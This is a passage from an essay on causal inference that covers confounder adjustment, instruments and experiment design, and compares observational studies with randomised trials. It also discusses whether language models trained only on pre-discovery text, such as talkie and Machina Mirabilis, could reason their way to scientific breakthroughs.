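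*Adjusting for measured confounders* handles common causes that appear in the records. A confounder is a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome, or stands in for one that does. The analyst compares treated with untreated people who have the same value z of the confounder, then averages over how common each value is in the population:

P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) P(z)

The invented drug shows this working. Among patients with high blood pressure, who make up 23.75% of the population, everyone who takes the drug survives, against 70% of those who don't. Among the rest, the drug cuts survival from 30.7% to 1.6%. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

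- with the drug: 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25
- without it: 0.2375 × 0.70 + 0.7625 × 0.307 ≈ 0.40

These are the survival rates that an experiment would find, and they come from the same records that made the drug look good. Three conditions have to hold. The variables in z must account for every non-causal route between treatment and outcome. None of them may be an effect of the treatment, since adjusting for an effect can create a false association, just as looking only at cars that won't start makes dead batteries and empty tanks seem related. And every group must contain both treated and untreated people. The method works in the example because doctors prescribe based on blood pressure and otherwise at random. If they also considered how ill a patient seemed but didn't record it, the same calculation could give the wrong answer, and no one could tell from the records.

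When the confounder is hidden, an *instrument* can help. An instrument is a variable that changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no cause with the outcome. Suppose a town holds a lottery for free gym membership, and 70% of the winners exercise instead of the usual 50%. Under model A, the share of winners who sleep well rises from 50% to 66%. Under models B and C it stays at 50%. Dividing the 16-point change in sleep by the 20-point change in exercise gives 0.8, which is the effect of exercise under model A. When exercise affects people differently, the ratio gives the average effect among those who exercised because they won, provided that winning stopped nobody from exercising. If the gym also had a sauna that helped winners sleep, the lottery would not be a valid instrument.

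*Non-Gaussian noise* can reveal the direction of a causal arrow from the shape of the data. Suppose X and a noise term E are independent, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y = X + E. Fitting a line that predicts Y from X leaves errors equal to E, which are unrelated to X. Fitting a line that predicts X from Y gives X = Y/2, with errors that depend on Y. When Y is near 2, X and E must both be near 1, so the error is close to zero. When Y is near 0, the error can be anything from −1 to 1. The errors are independent of the predictor only in the true causal direction. If the variables were bell-shaped (Gaussian), the errors would be independent in both directions, and this test could not identify the true one.

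The basic method, called LiNGAM, requires linear effects, independent noise terms of which at most one is Gaussian, no feedback, and no hidden common causes. Gregorini and colleagues note that other methods extend the idea to non-linear effects. This approach cannot help with the exercise survey, because its table stays the same when the two variables are swapped.

*Data from several environments* help when the environments differ in some mechanisms and share others. Suppose that in a second town 80% of people exercise, and 90% of exercisers and 10% of the others still sleep well. Under model A, the towns differ only in how many people exercise. Under model B, they must differ in two ways that happen to match. The share of good sleepers must rise from 50% to 74%, and the influence of sleep on exercise must change so that 97% of good sleepers exercise instead of 90%, and 31% of bad sleepers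 instead of 10%. If towns usually differ in one mechanism at a time, model A is a much better explanation.

But model C fits the second town just as well as A, because a higher share of regular jobs would produce the same figures. To tell A from C, the analyst needs to know that whatever differed between the towns affected exercise directly and did not affect the hidden cause. Without that knowledge, even data from a hundred towns might not be enough.

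These assumptions make a quantity identifiable by adding knowledge that the records do not contain. Some of it can come from other data, such as an earlier study of how doctors prescribe. Some can only come from knowing how people made the records. Whether the assumptions hold in real hospitals and towns is an empirical question, so a reasoner with perfect logic could still get it wrong.

### How many experiments it takes

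Experiments replace many of these assumptions. Randomising a variable removes the influence of its usual causes, so any remaining association between it and the other variables comes from its own effects. Eberhardt and colleagues worked out how many experiments are enough to recover a whole causal graph.

An experimenter can test whether one variable, S, directly affects another, W, by randomising S but not W. If W still varies with S whatever other variables she holds fixed, S directly affects W. If W doesn't respond, either W affects S or the two have no direct link. To find out which, she needs a second experiment that randomises W but not S, or randomises neither. Randomising both at once doesn't show whether either directly affects the other.

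If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to determine the causal relations among N variables when N is greater than 2. In the worst case, all N − 1 are necessary, even if the experimenter chooses each one based on earlier results. Randomising many variables independently in the same experiment reduces the number to log₂ N + 1, rounded down.

Eight variables can be numbered 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomises the four variables whose first digit is 1, and two more experiments do the same for the second and third digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so in some experiment exactly one of them is randomised. A round of plain observation, which Eberhardt and colleagues count as an experiment, shows which pairs have a direct link. The total is four experiments instead of seven, and with 1,024 variables it is 11 instead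 of 1,023. If the experimenter can randomise at most 16 variables at a time, their formula gives 191 experiments for 1,024 variables.

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly shows that a set of experiments determines the graph if, for every arrow, at least one experiment sets exactly one of the two variables the arrow connects.

The counts assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in who enters the sample. They also assume that the experimenter knows exactly which variables are independent in each experiment, which in practice would take unlimited samples. Eberhardt and colleagues describe their bounds as combinatorial rather than statistical, so one "experiment" might involve ten patients or ten million. Prior knowledge can lower the count. Someone who knows the time order of all the variables, and that there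 are no hidden causes, may need no experiments at all.

For systems with hidden causes, it is only a conjecture that N experiments on single variables, or 2 log₂ N experiments on many variables at once, should always reveal the causal relations among N observed variables. The sleep survey fits this conjecture, because two interventions, one on exercise and one on sleep, distinguish models A, B and C.

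Gregorini and colleagues tested how much interventions help when samples are limited. They simulated small networks of variables with linear effects and Gaussian noise, which rules out inferring causal direction from non-Gaussian noise. Their program DODO first observes the system, then sets each variable in turn to an unusually high value, and keeps the arrows whose effects persist. In the hardest setting it recovered the graph almost perfectly. Its F1 score, which penalises both missing and invented arrows, was about 0.25 above that of the best rival, a method that learned from observation alone and scored about 0.7. With very few samples, DODO lost its lead because it must divide them between observing and intervening. The comparison measures the value of interventional data, and the result would be the same if a technician had carried out the interventions.

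### Does a system have to act to understand causes?

In Bengio's plan for an AI without goals, a world model proposes theories that explain the data and assigns each a probability. Bengio and colleagues want these theories to be causal models. Some critics reply that the plan depends on conditional probabilities, which capture only associations, no matter how much training data there is. Without causal assumptions or actions, they argue, no system can deduce the right causal model. Reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, lets AI learn new causal relations, but it is the kind of training Bengio wants to avoid.

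The critics have found a real difficulty. Bengio and colleagues describe a causal model as a graph that breaks knowledge of a distribution into simpler mechanisms, but the sleep survey can be broken down in two ways. Model A starts with the share of people who exercise and adds the chance that exercisers and non-exercisers each sleep well. Model B starts with the share who sleep well and adds the chance that good and poor sleepers each exercise. Both graphs fit the table exactly, so the fit doesn't show which one is causal.

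However, a world model that assigns probabilities to theories doesn't have to choose one. If it gave models A, B and C equal weight, it would put the chance of sleeping well under compulsory exercise at (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 63%, and its output could show that this figure is an average over three incompatible theories. The correct probability would still be unknown, but the model would not be treating correlation as causation.

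The critics say that a system needs causal assumptions *or* actions, so their argument also allows it to do without actions if it has the assumptions. Defenders of the plan reply that these are easy to find, because causes generally precede effects and people are usually right when they write that one thing causes another. The critics answer that time order does not settle much, and in the sleep survey it does not rule out model C. They add that a system which collects the causal claims people have written down is indexing knowledge rather than doing science.

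The second assumption, that people's causal language is mostly right, matters far more. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his own proof that observational data cannot answer causal questions. He had not considered that the training text might contain causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder no longer hold when the data is text that may describe interventions and counterfactuals. He compared the situation to learning from teachers who cannot experiment and who learned from books themselves. A model trained on medical journals has read about thousands of trials, and the hierarchy theorem does not prevent it from using them.

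Butkus and Kriegeskorte (*Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, 2025) tested this point experimentally. They generated all 59,049 possible systems of a simple type, with four variables and linear effects, and described them in an invented language. Some sentences reported noisy results of interventions on a system, and others gave the exact answer to a counterfactual question about one. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the next word of these sentences.

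For 1,000 systems, the model was given intervention results but no worked counterfactuals. It still answered counterfactual questions about these systems with a mean error of 0.016, compared with 2.2 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. When the researchers altered the model's internal record of one effect, its answers changed as they would if the real effect had changed.

The model never acted on any system. By the hierarchy theorem, data from interventions alone almost always leaves some counterfactual question open. The result is consistent with the theorem because every system had the same simple form. The model could learn that form from the worked answers for the other 58,049 systems, which gave it the missing assumption. Real systems are less uniform, so the experiment proves that passive training can produce causal understanding in principle, but it is much weaker evidence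 about how often this happens.

Ordinary text is a messier source. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that scientific writing trains models in causal reasoning because much of it describes interventions, such as how clamping one variable breaks a false correlation between two others. Pietsch (2026) goes further in *Words as Difference Makers*, arguing that language models learn causal structure by comparing word sequences across a huge range of contexts to find which words make a difference, much as an experimenter varies one circumstance at a time. The parallel is only partial because a reader, unlike an experimenter, doesn't decide what varies. A commenter in the forum discussion *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind* observes that records of people making decisions and living with the results carry some information about causes. They do, but people choose for reasons,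 as the doctors with the invented drug did, and those reasons can confound the records.

There is also evidence that models use this information poorly. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević conjectures that language models answer causal questions correctly only when they can recite the relevant causal facts from their training text. This supports the critics' charge of indexing, although a model can answer a question that a trial has settled by reciting the trial's result. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports that models trained to infer causal graphs from statistics score well on familiar tests but far worse when only the variable names change.

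Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, studied how a model behaves when given both observational and interventional data. He trained small language models on simulated worlds and tested them on 50 in which a hidden cause made X and Y move in opposite directions in observational records, although raising X raised Y. Each model read four records from a world and predicted the effect of setting X. With four observational records, it got the direction right in 7 worlds and reversed it in 29. With four records of interventions on X, it got the direction right in 41 and reversed it in 4, about what sampling noise would produce.

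The model's failures with purely observational records are expected, since nothing in those records indicated the correct direction. It is more worrying that when two of the four records came from interventions, the model was right in only 18 worlds and reversed the direction in 19. Deleting the observational records when the question was asked largely restored its ability, so the model had learned to use interventions, but the correlations overrode them. A larger version, with 0.93 billion parameters, still reversed the direction far more often when observational records were present. Xun's models are tiny by current standards, so the result shows that a model can fail this way, but not that large systems must.

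Another weakness of the reply that text records the causes is that knowing the mechanism is not enough. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) restates the hierarchy theorem to say that neither data nor causal assumptions alone determine the results of interventions. For example, someone who knew exactly how the invented drug affects each group, but thought that half of all patients had high blood pressure, would calculate about 51% survival with the drug and 50% without it, and would conclude that it does no harm.

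Plečko and colleagues tested whether models know such proportions. They asked questions such as whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, and compared the spread of each model's answers with the real figures from ten large sources of American statistics on health, income, crime and other subjects. The models did poorly overall. This is a failure of recall more than a limit in principle, because the surveys are public and a system could look the numbers up. Plečko and colleagues also prove only that a model with the wrong proportions is not guaranteed to be right about interventions, not that it will be wrong.

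Acting doesn't remove the need for assumptions either. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning trains machines on interventions, and placed it at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program that has tried two moves many times can estimate which wins more often, but it can't infer anything from those trials alone about a third move it hasn't tried, or about the combined effect of two actions it has only tried separately. For that it needs a causal model, as a reader would. An agent's trials must also be well designed. If the insulin pump gives more insulin whenever blood sugar is high, its log will show high sugar and high doses together. To learn what insulin does, the pump will have to vary the dose independently of blood sugar.

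The critics are right that observation alone leaves more than one causal explanation open, but this doesn't show that a system must act to understand causes. They have a strong case on questions that nobody has tested. For example, no journal records what a newly designed molecule does in a human liver. A reader can reason from similar molecules, assuming the new one behaves like them, or wait until somebody tests it. A system that considers several causal models can at least work out which test would distinguish between them.

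## How often do observational studies agree with experiments?

Researchers cannot tell from observational data alone whether the assumptions behind a causal conclusion hold, but they can check the conclusion against an experiment on the same question if there is one. Economists, advertisers and doctors have made this comparison for hundreds of experiments.

### Job training

In the 1970s an American programme called National Supported Work gave up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects. The organisers decided at random who got a place. Most of the men were former addicts, former offenders or school dropouts. Among the men the economist Robert LaLonde studied, 297 received training and 425 did not. The training raised the first group's 1978 earnings by about $886 on average.

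In 1986, LaLonde asked whether an analyst could have found that figure without the random assignment. He replaced the control group with men from two national surveys. The standard methods of the time then gave widely scattered estimates, many of them large and negative, as if training had lowered earnings. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to show which estimates were close. Imbens and Xu (2024) point out in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that the survey men were very different from the men in the programme. In 1975 the survey men had earned about $14,000 or $19,000 on average, depending on the survey, compared with $3,000 for the men in the programme.

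Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached the opposite conclusion in 1999. They used only the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record (185 trained, 260 not), for whom the experiment gave an effect of $1,794. They estimated each man's probability of being in the programme, called a *propensity score*, from his recorded traits, and compared trained men only with survey men who had similar scores. Their estimates came close to the experimental one.

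Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten estimators, several using machine learning. With one survey, after they removed people who had no counterpart in the other group, the estimates clustered around the experimental result. With the other survey, all the estimates were negative, while the matching experimental figure was $306, although the samples were too small to rule out chance. Most estimates were also negative with LaLonde's original sample of men. The 1999 success therefore depended heavily on one combination of sample and survey. Even with that combination, the estimates were accurate only on average. Predicted effects for individual men ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, compared with a range of −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data.

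An analyst without the experimental results could still have detected a problem with a *placebo test*, which applies the same method to an outcome that the treatment cannot have changed, such as earnings in 1975, before the training. Every estimator that used the survey data produced a large "effect" on 1975 earnings, so the groups differed in some way that the adjustment had missed. This does not prove that the main estimates were biased, because the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings and the placebo test cannot. Imbens and Xu contrast this with a study of lottery players in Massachusetts, which had six years of earlier earnings for each player and passed its placebo tests.

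### Advertising

LaLonde had only a few facts about each man, whereas Facebook has thousands about each user. Facebook also runs experiments in which a random group never sees an advertisement. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) used 15 of these experiments to test observational methods, which often failed to match the experimental results. According to a later summary by Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023), the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three in half of the studies.

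Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) made a larger comparison in *Close Enough?*, using 663 advertising experiments with a median of about 7.3 million users each. They set aside the random control group and compared people who had seen the advertisement with people who were eligible but happened not to see it. They used deep learning models to adjust for more than 5,000 features, including past purchases and Facebook's estimate of how likely each user was to respond.

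In the experiments, the median advertisement raised purchases by 5%. The better of the two observational methods estimated a median of 24%, and the other estimated 64%. Even the better method differed significantly from the experiment about three-quarters of the time. Both methods usually came closer to the truth than an unadjusted comparison did. Errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, but they were still large.

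Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook fills each advertising space through an automatic auction, based partly on how likely the user is to respond. It does not usually store the details of these auctions, so the data lack much of what determined who saw the advertisement. They cite Tunuguntla, who built his own bidding system, kept the auction records and recovered the experimental result.

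### Medicines

Observational studies of drugs have a better record. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2023) describes the RCT-DUPLICATE project, which chose 32 drug trials that seemed reproducible with American insurance claims. For each trial, the researchers found eligible patients in the claims who had just started one of the treatments, then matched the two groups on more than 100 characteristics. They registered each analysis plan before they looked at the effects.

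In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, patients on the drug had cardiovascular events at 0.87 times the rate of the others. The raw claims data gave a ratio of 0.57, which greatly overstated the benefit, and matching brought it to 0.82. But in IMPACT, a trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease, the ratio was 0.85 in favour of the new treatment, while the matched claims data gave 1.13, which suggested harm.

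The pairs in which the claims study closely reproduced the trial's design agreed much better, although the team sorted them this way after the fact. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 such pairs from 49 studies and found the same pattern, with weaker agreement overall. Agreement was worse for cancer registries. In *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce 141 cancer trials from a national registry that does not record how physically able patients were or which chemotherapy drugs they received.

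| Comparison | Pairs | Correlation between effects | Estimate inside the trial's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Schneeweiss, all | 32 | 0.82 | 66% |
| Close emulations | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Others | 16 | 0.53 | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues, all | 106 | 0.58 | 69% |
| Close emulations | 62 | 0.83 | 79% |
| Kumar and colleagues, with adjustment | 141 | 0.26 | 70% |

Chance alone keeps the last column below 100%. If two equally large trials measured the same effect, the second estimate would fall inside the first one's 95% interval only about 83% of the time. The close emulations agree with the trials about as often as repeat trials would. The 70% for cancer is less impressive than it looks, because half of those trials had fewer than 400 patients, and an estimate is more likely to fall inside the wide interval of a small trial. The adjusted registry analysis found a significant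 difference in survival for 57 of the 92 cancer trials that had found none.

Averages also make observational studies look more accurate than they are, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* covers 29 earlier reviews and finds no significant difference on average between observational studies and experiments, but "extreme" differences in 43% of comparisons. The average might reassure a health ministry that wants to know whether drug research is biased as a whole, but it should not reassure a doctor with a question about one drug.

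### Hormone therapy

Almost all of these emulations came after the trial had reported, so the researchers could know what answer to expect. With hormone therapy for the menopause, the observational studies came first. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that by 1998, pooled studies had linked the therapy to about a third less coronary heart disease, with a relative risk of 0.70 for oestrogen alone and 0.66 for oestrogen with progestin. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which had randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the combined therapy or a placebo, reported a relative rate of 1.29, so the therapy had apparently increased the risk of heart disease.

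The usual explanation is that women who chose hormones were healthier and wealthier to begin with. But the trial and the observational studies also addressed somewhat different questions. Most women in the trial started treatment long after menopause, and later analyses suggested that younger women may have a different risk, as *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* explains. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* compares 26 trials with 47 observational studies and also finds that the trial participants were older and had more disease. Both kinds of study showed more blood clots in the veins, but only the observational studies showed fewer heart attacks.

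Some of the early studies also compared women who were already taking hormones with women who were not. That comparison leaves out women who had a heart attack soon after starting and then stopped or died. In *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (2008), Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed one of the largest cohorts, the Nurses' Health Study, counting from the day each woman started hormones, as a trial does. Most of the apparent protection from combined therapy disappeared. So some of the error came from the analysis, and a careful analyst could have avoided it using the same records.

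### Could the analysts have known?

The size of a dataset is a poor guide to whether its results can be trusted. The cancer registry analyses covered 1.3 million patients, compared with 85,000 in the trials, and the Facebook data had billions of entries. It matters more whether the records contain the factors that determined who got the treatment, and an analyst can often find that out beforehand by asking how doctors prescribe or how an auction works. Some disagreement can also be predicted from a trial's design. In a re-analysis of RCT-DUPLICATE that Wang and colleagues describe, much of the disagreement was associated with three features: treatment that began in hospital, drugs that take a long time to work, and trials that took patients off their usual medicine on entry. Trials with the last feature partly measure the effect of stopping the old medicine, which patients in ordinary care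 rarely do.

These signs predict agreement only weakly. The best combination of features in the review by Wang and colleagues explained about 10% of the variation in how far pairs differed, and Kumar and colleagues found no feature of a cancer trial that predicted agreement. The review also cites an earlier comparison by Hemkens and colleagues, which covered 16 questions on which the observational study came out before the trial. Those observational studies exaggerated the effect on mortality by a factor of about 1.3. RCT-DUPLICATE predicted the results of two trials before they were public. It predicted 0.91 for CAROLINA, which found 0.98, and 1.35 for PRONOUNCE, which found 1.28. Both predictions were close, but the uncertainty in the PRONOUNCE result ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any prediction would have counted as agreeing.

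An analyst can therefore often recognise a hopeless case, but confirming a good one is much harder. A more capable reader could run every placebo test, spot every design flaw and avoid many of the errors above, but it still could not recover a fact that nobody recorded.

### Astronomy

Astronomers cannot run experiments on stars, yet they know in some detail what stars are made of, what powers them and how long they last. One reason is that star clusters provide natural comparisons. The stars in a cluster formed together from one cloud, so they have nearly the same age, composition and distance and differ mainly in mass. In older clusters the heavy stars have already swollen and faded while the light ones still burn steadily, which shows that heavy stars use up their fuel sooner. This comparison avoids a problem with observational studies of drugs, where doctors choose treatments based on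 how they expect patients to do. Selection can still mislead astronomers, because bright stars are easier to see and a careless survey will make them seem more common than they are.

Astronomers also use laboratory results. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element emits its own set of colours when heated, and the same pattern in starlight reveals which elements a star contains. When laboratory physics and observation disagree, finding out which is wrong can take further work on Earth. From the late 1960s Raymond Davis's detector, deep in an American mine, caught only about a third of the neutrinos (light, barely detectable particles) that the theory of the Sun predicted. Either the theory was wrong, or neutrinos changed on their way from the Sun into types that the detector could not register. In 2002 a Canadian detector that could register every type found the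 predicted total, so the neutrinos had changed type. A Japanese detector then observed a similar change in particles from nuclear reactors, whose output engineers can calculate.

Scientists can check that a theory does more than fit old data by testing its predictions against new observations, as when they found Neptune close to where Newton's theory predicted. In 2014 astronomers saw four images of one exploding star, because the gravity of a galaxy in front of it had bent its light along several paths. Using models of the mass in that region, they predicted another image from light still travelling along a longer path. It appeared in December 2015, about where and when they expected.

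Astronomy is on step two of the five-step ladder because much of its causal knowledge comes from other people's experiments. It can get stuck where laboratory experiments can't help. For example, the outer parts of galaxies rotate faster than the gravity of their visible matter allows. Most astronomers infer that galaxies contain unseen dark matter, while a minority prefer to change the law of gravity. Decades of laboratory searches have not confirmed a dark matter particle.

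### Hacking's argument

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that intervention gives the best reason to believe in things nobody can see. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described physicists who were looking for fragments of electric charge on a tiny niobium ball. They changed the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons. Hacking held that a particle is real if people can spray it at something else to get a result. Theories of the electron have changed several times while people have remained able to use electrons, so he was more confident that electrons exist than that any particular theory of them is true.

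In *Extragalactic Reality* (1989), Ian Hacking argued that astronomers cannot manipulate gravitational lenses, the masses that bend light, and so lack what he considered the best reason for believing in them.

Dudley Shapere replied in *Astronomy and Antirealism* (1993) that scientists can use a thing to learn about something else without manipulating it. Astronomers use gravitational lenses to magnify galaxies otherwise too faint to see. The 2015 image strengthens his case, since the models' prediction of it would be hard to explain if no such lens existed.

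Other critics object that physicists need a lot of theory to know that what they are spraying is electrons. Eighteenth-century chemists believed they were moving a substance called phlogiston from charcoal into ore, and they got metal every time, although phlogiston does not exist. Hacking's test is stricter, because it requires instruments that use a thing's particular properties to investigate something else, and no instrument ever did that with phlogiston. But the example shows that people can reliably produce a result while being wrong about what causes it.

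Intervention still has an advantage that the replies don't address. Spraying the ball and watching its charge change rules out many rival explanations at once, as random assignment does in a drug trial, while an astronomer has to exclude them one at a time. But most people with good reason to believe in electrons, including most scientists, have never sprayed any.

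## What have AI systems discovered from existing data?

AI systems have produced scientific results without running any experiments, which is some evidence of how much earlier scientists left undiscovered in existing data. These results are hard to interpret, because a model trained on modern texts may have learned the answers from those texts. For example, a correct explanation of relativity from such a model is no evidence that it could have discovered relativity.

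### The Einstein test

One way around this is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Researchers proposed this in 2025 and called it the *Einstein test*. Their version lets the system request experiments, and human assistants supply any result that scientists of the time could have obtained. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, suggested a version that uses text alone. He asked whether a model trained only on text written by 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The original version puts the system on step three of the ladder, and Hassabis's puts it on step two. The difference may not matter much for relativity, since the anomaly in Mercury's orbit had already been published.

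Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of an article by Philip Ball in *Nature*, Hla gave the model descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of other observations that physicists could already make. He also gave it Einstein's elevator, a thought experiment about a person in a closed box who cannot tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the box is speeding up through empty space.

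The model's best answer on the photoelectric effect was that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the light quantum that Einstein proposed in 1905, but the model did not develop the idea. Most of its answers sounded like old physics books but did not connect the facts.

One near miss among many failures is weak evidence, because a reader who knows the right answer will notice the one reply that resembles it. The elevator is also a large hint. Einstein had the idea behind it in 1907, after the model's texts end, so a model that reasoned from the elevator to curved space would have been given his main premise.

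Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text published before 1931. They propose testing such models on later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, but their own results concern smaller steps. They showed models of this kind a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie saw a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This goes beyond what a library held in 1930, but only slightly.

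Any success would raise the suspicion that later text had leaked into the training data. When Levine and colleagues asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. It could also give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. Later text can leak in because archives contain misdated documents and old books with modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their documents for anachronisms, but some still got through. They also used modern AI models to train talkie to hold a conversation, and they acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to 1930.

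Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to close both gaps. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from the books, and built their model's example answers almost entirely from words in the historical source texts. They then measured how poorly the model predicted descriptions of events, in bits per byte of text. Its error rose for events after 1913, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, found that error on later events also rose in models of older text whose training data did not end in 1840, including one whose training collection contained the test document itself. Rising error therefore doesn't prove that the training data is free of later text.

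A failure is also hard to interpret, because the historical models are weak. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions. Most questions offer four answers, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
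| Luo and colleagues' model | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On the harder set, Machina Mirabilis did no better than guessing. A model that weak would not be expected to invent quantum mechanics, so its failure to do so is almost no evidence about whether the physics of 1900 contained enough clues. The comparison is a little unfair to models trained on old text, since some questions assume modern knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the gap between talkie and a model of the same design trained on modern text roughly halved.

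Larger historical models will need more and cleaner text. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate they could collect more than a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model that matches GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Even then, the Einstein test would be run on a model at the level of 2022, unless better training methods get more out of the same text.

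Another approach is to test a modern model on disguised discoveries. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark results as puzzles without their technical terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that such disguises can hide too much or too little. A model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the facts in episodes from the history of science. One was the discovery of quasicrystals, a new kind of solid that the chemist Linus Pauling had explained away as ordinary crystals grown together. When the researchers named the episodes, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When they replaced every name with a neutral label, its accuracy fell to 48%, which is chance. Relativity was the exception, at 100% with or without names, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognizable whatever letters are used.

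The study covers one model and five episodes, two of them invented, but it suggests that the model was mostly recalling the outcomes. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested testing models on a discovery too recent to be in their training data. This avoids both leakage and the need for weak models trained only on historical text, but the test must be run before models are trained on text about the discovery.

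### Can a language model invent a new premise?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks larger models would not solve the problem. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. *Deduction* works out the consequences of premises, *induction* generalises from many cases, and *abduction* proposes a cause that would explain a surprising fact. Zahavy thinks AI is already good at induction and quickly getting good at deduction. He considers it plausible that a language model could derive general relativity if given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. The model might even detect by itself that the constant speed of light in electromagnetism conflicts with Newton's absolute time.

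Zahavy thinks an AI system trained only on text could not have come up with the equivalence principle, which holds that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Nobody could deduce the principle, because it was a premise of general relativity. Induction would have helped little, since Newton's theory fitted almost every observation and a program that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce. Zahavy thinks such a program would sooner have proposed an extra planet, Vulcan, than a new account of space and time. He believes Einstein reached the principle by imagining what a person would feel while falling from a roof or standing in an accelerating box, and a system that has only read about falling has no such sensations.

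The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy accepts that language models can do ordinary abduction, such as picking the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms. He says the only kind of abduction they can't do is inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

Zahavy's point about errors is only partly right, because Mercury's orbit did count against Newton's theory. But a language model learns by predicting text, and Mercury's orbit takes up only a few pages in a few books. Predicting those pages badly would barely increase its training loss.

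The claim about the body has attracted more replies, and *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes two of them. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations another way, starting from special relativity, quantum theory and a massless particle that carries gravity. Most of the rest was deduction, though Feynman, unlike Einstein, knew which equations he was hoping to find. Farmer argues that some leaps consist of recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same, which a diagram can reveal. Recognising that inertial mass equals gravitational mass may be one such leap.

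Balani and Panda add the case of Max Planck. Classical physics implied that hot bodies would radiate infinite energy. In 1900, Planck proposed that they exchange energy with light only in discrete amounts, E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a new constant. He changed an assumption about how energy is distributed, without help from any bodily sensation.

Planck's discovery is a good counterexample to the need for a body, but it doesn't support their further claim that he had no dataset to work from. Physicists in Berlin had just measured the radiation of hot objects at long wavelengths, and Planck used their results to find a formula before he could explain why it worked.

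Balani and Panda think AI systems lack a penalty for being wrong. Planck had to give up a theory that predicted infinity, whereas a language model that answers questions with fixed parameters loses nothing when it is wrong. They cite tests in which the uncertainty of a model's output hardly changed as the problems got harder, even though its accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. The tests show a real weakness, but they don't show that the penalty has to be physical, as Balani and Panda believe. An ordinary program can drop any theory whose predictions fail, and Solomonoff's ideal reasoner does the same without a body or a penalty.

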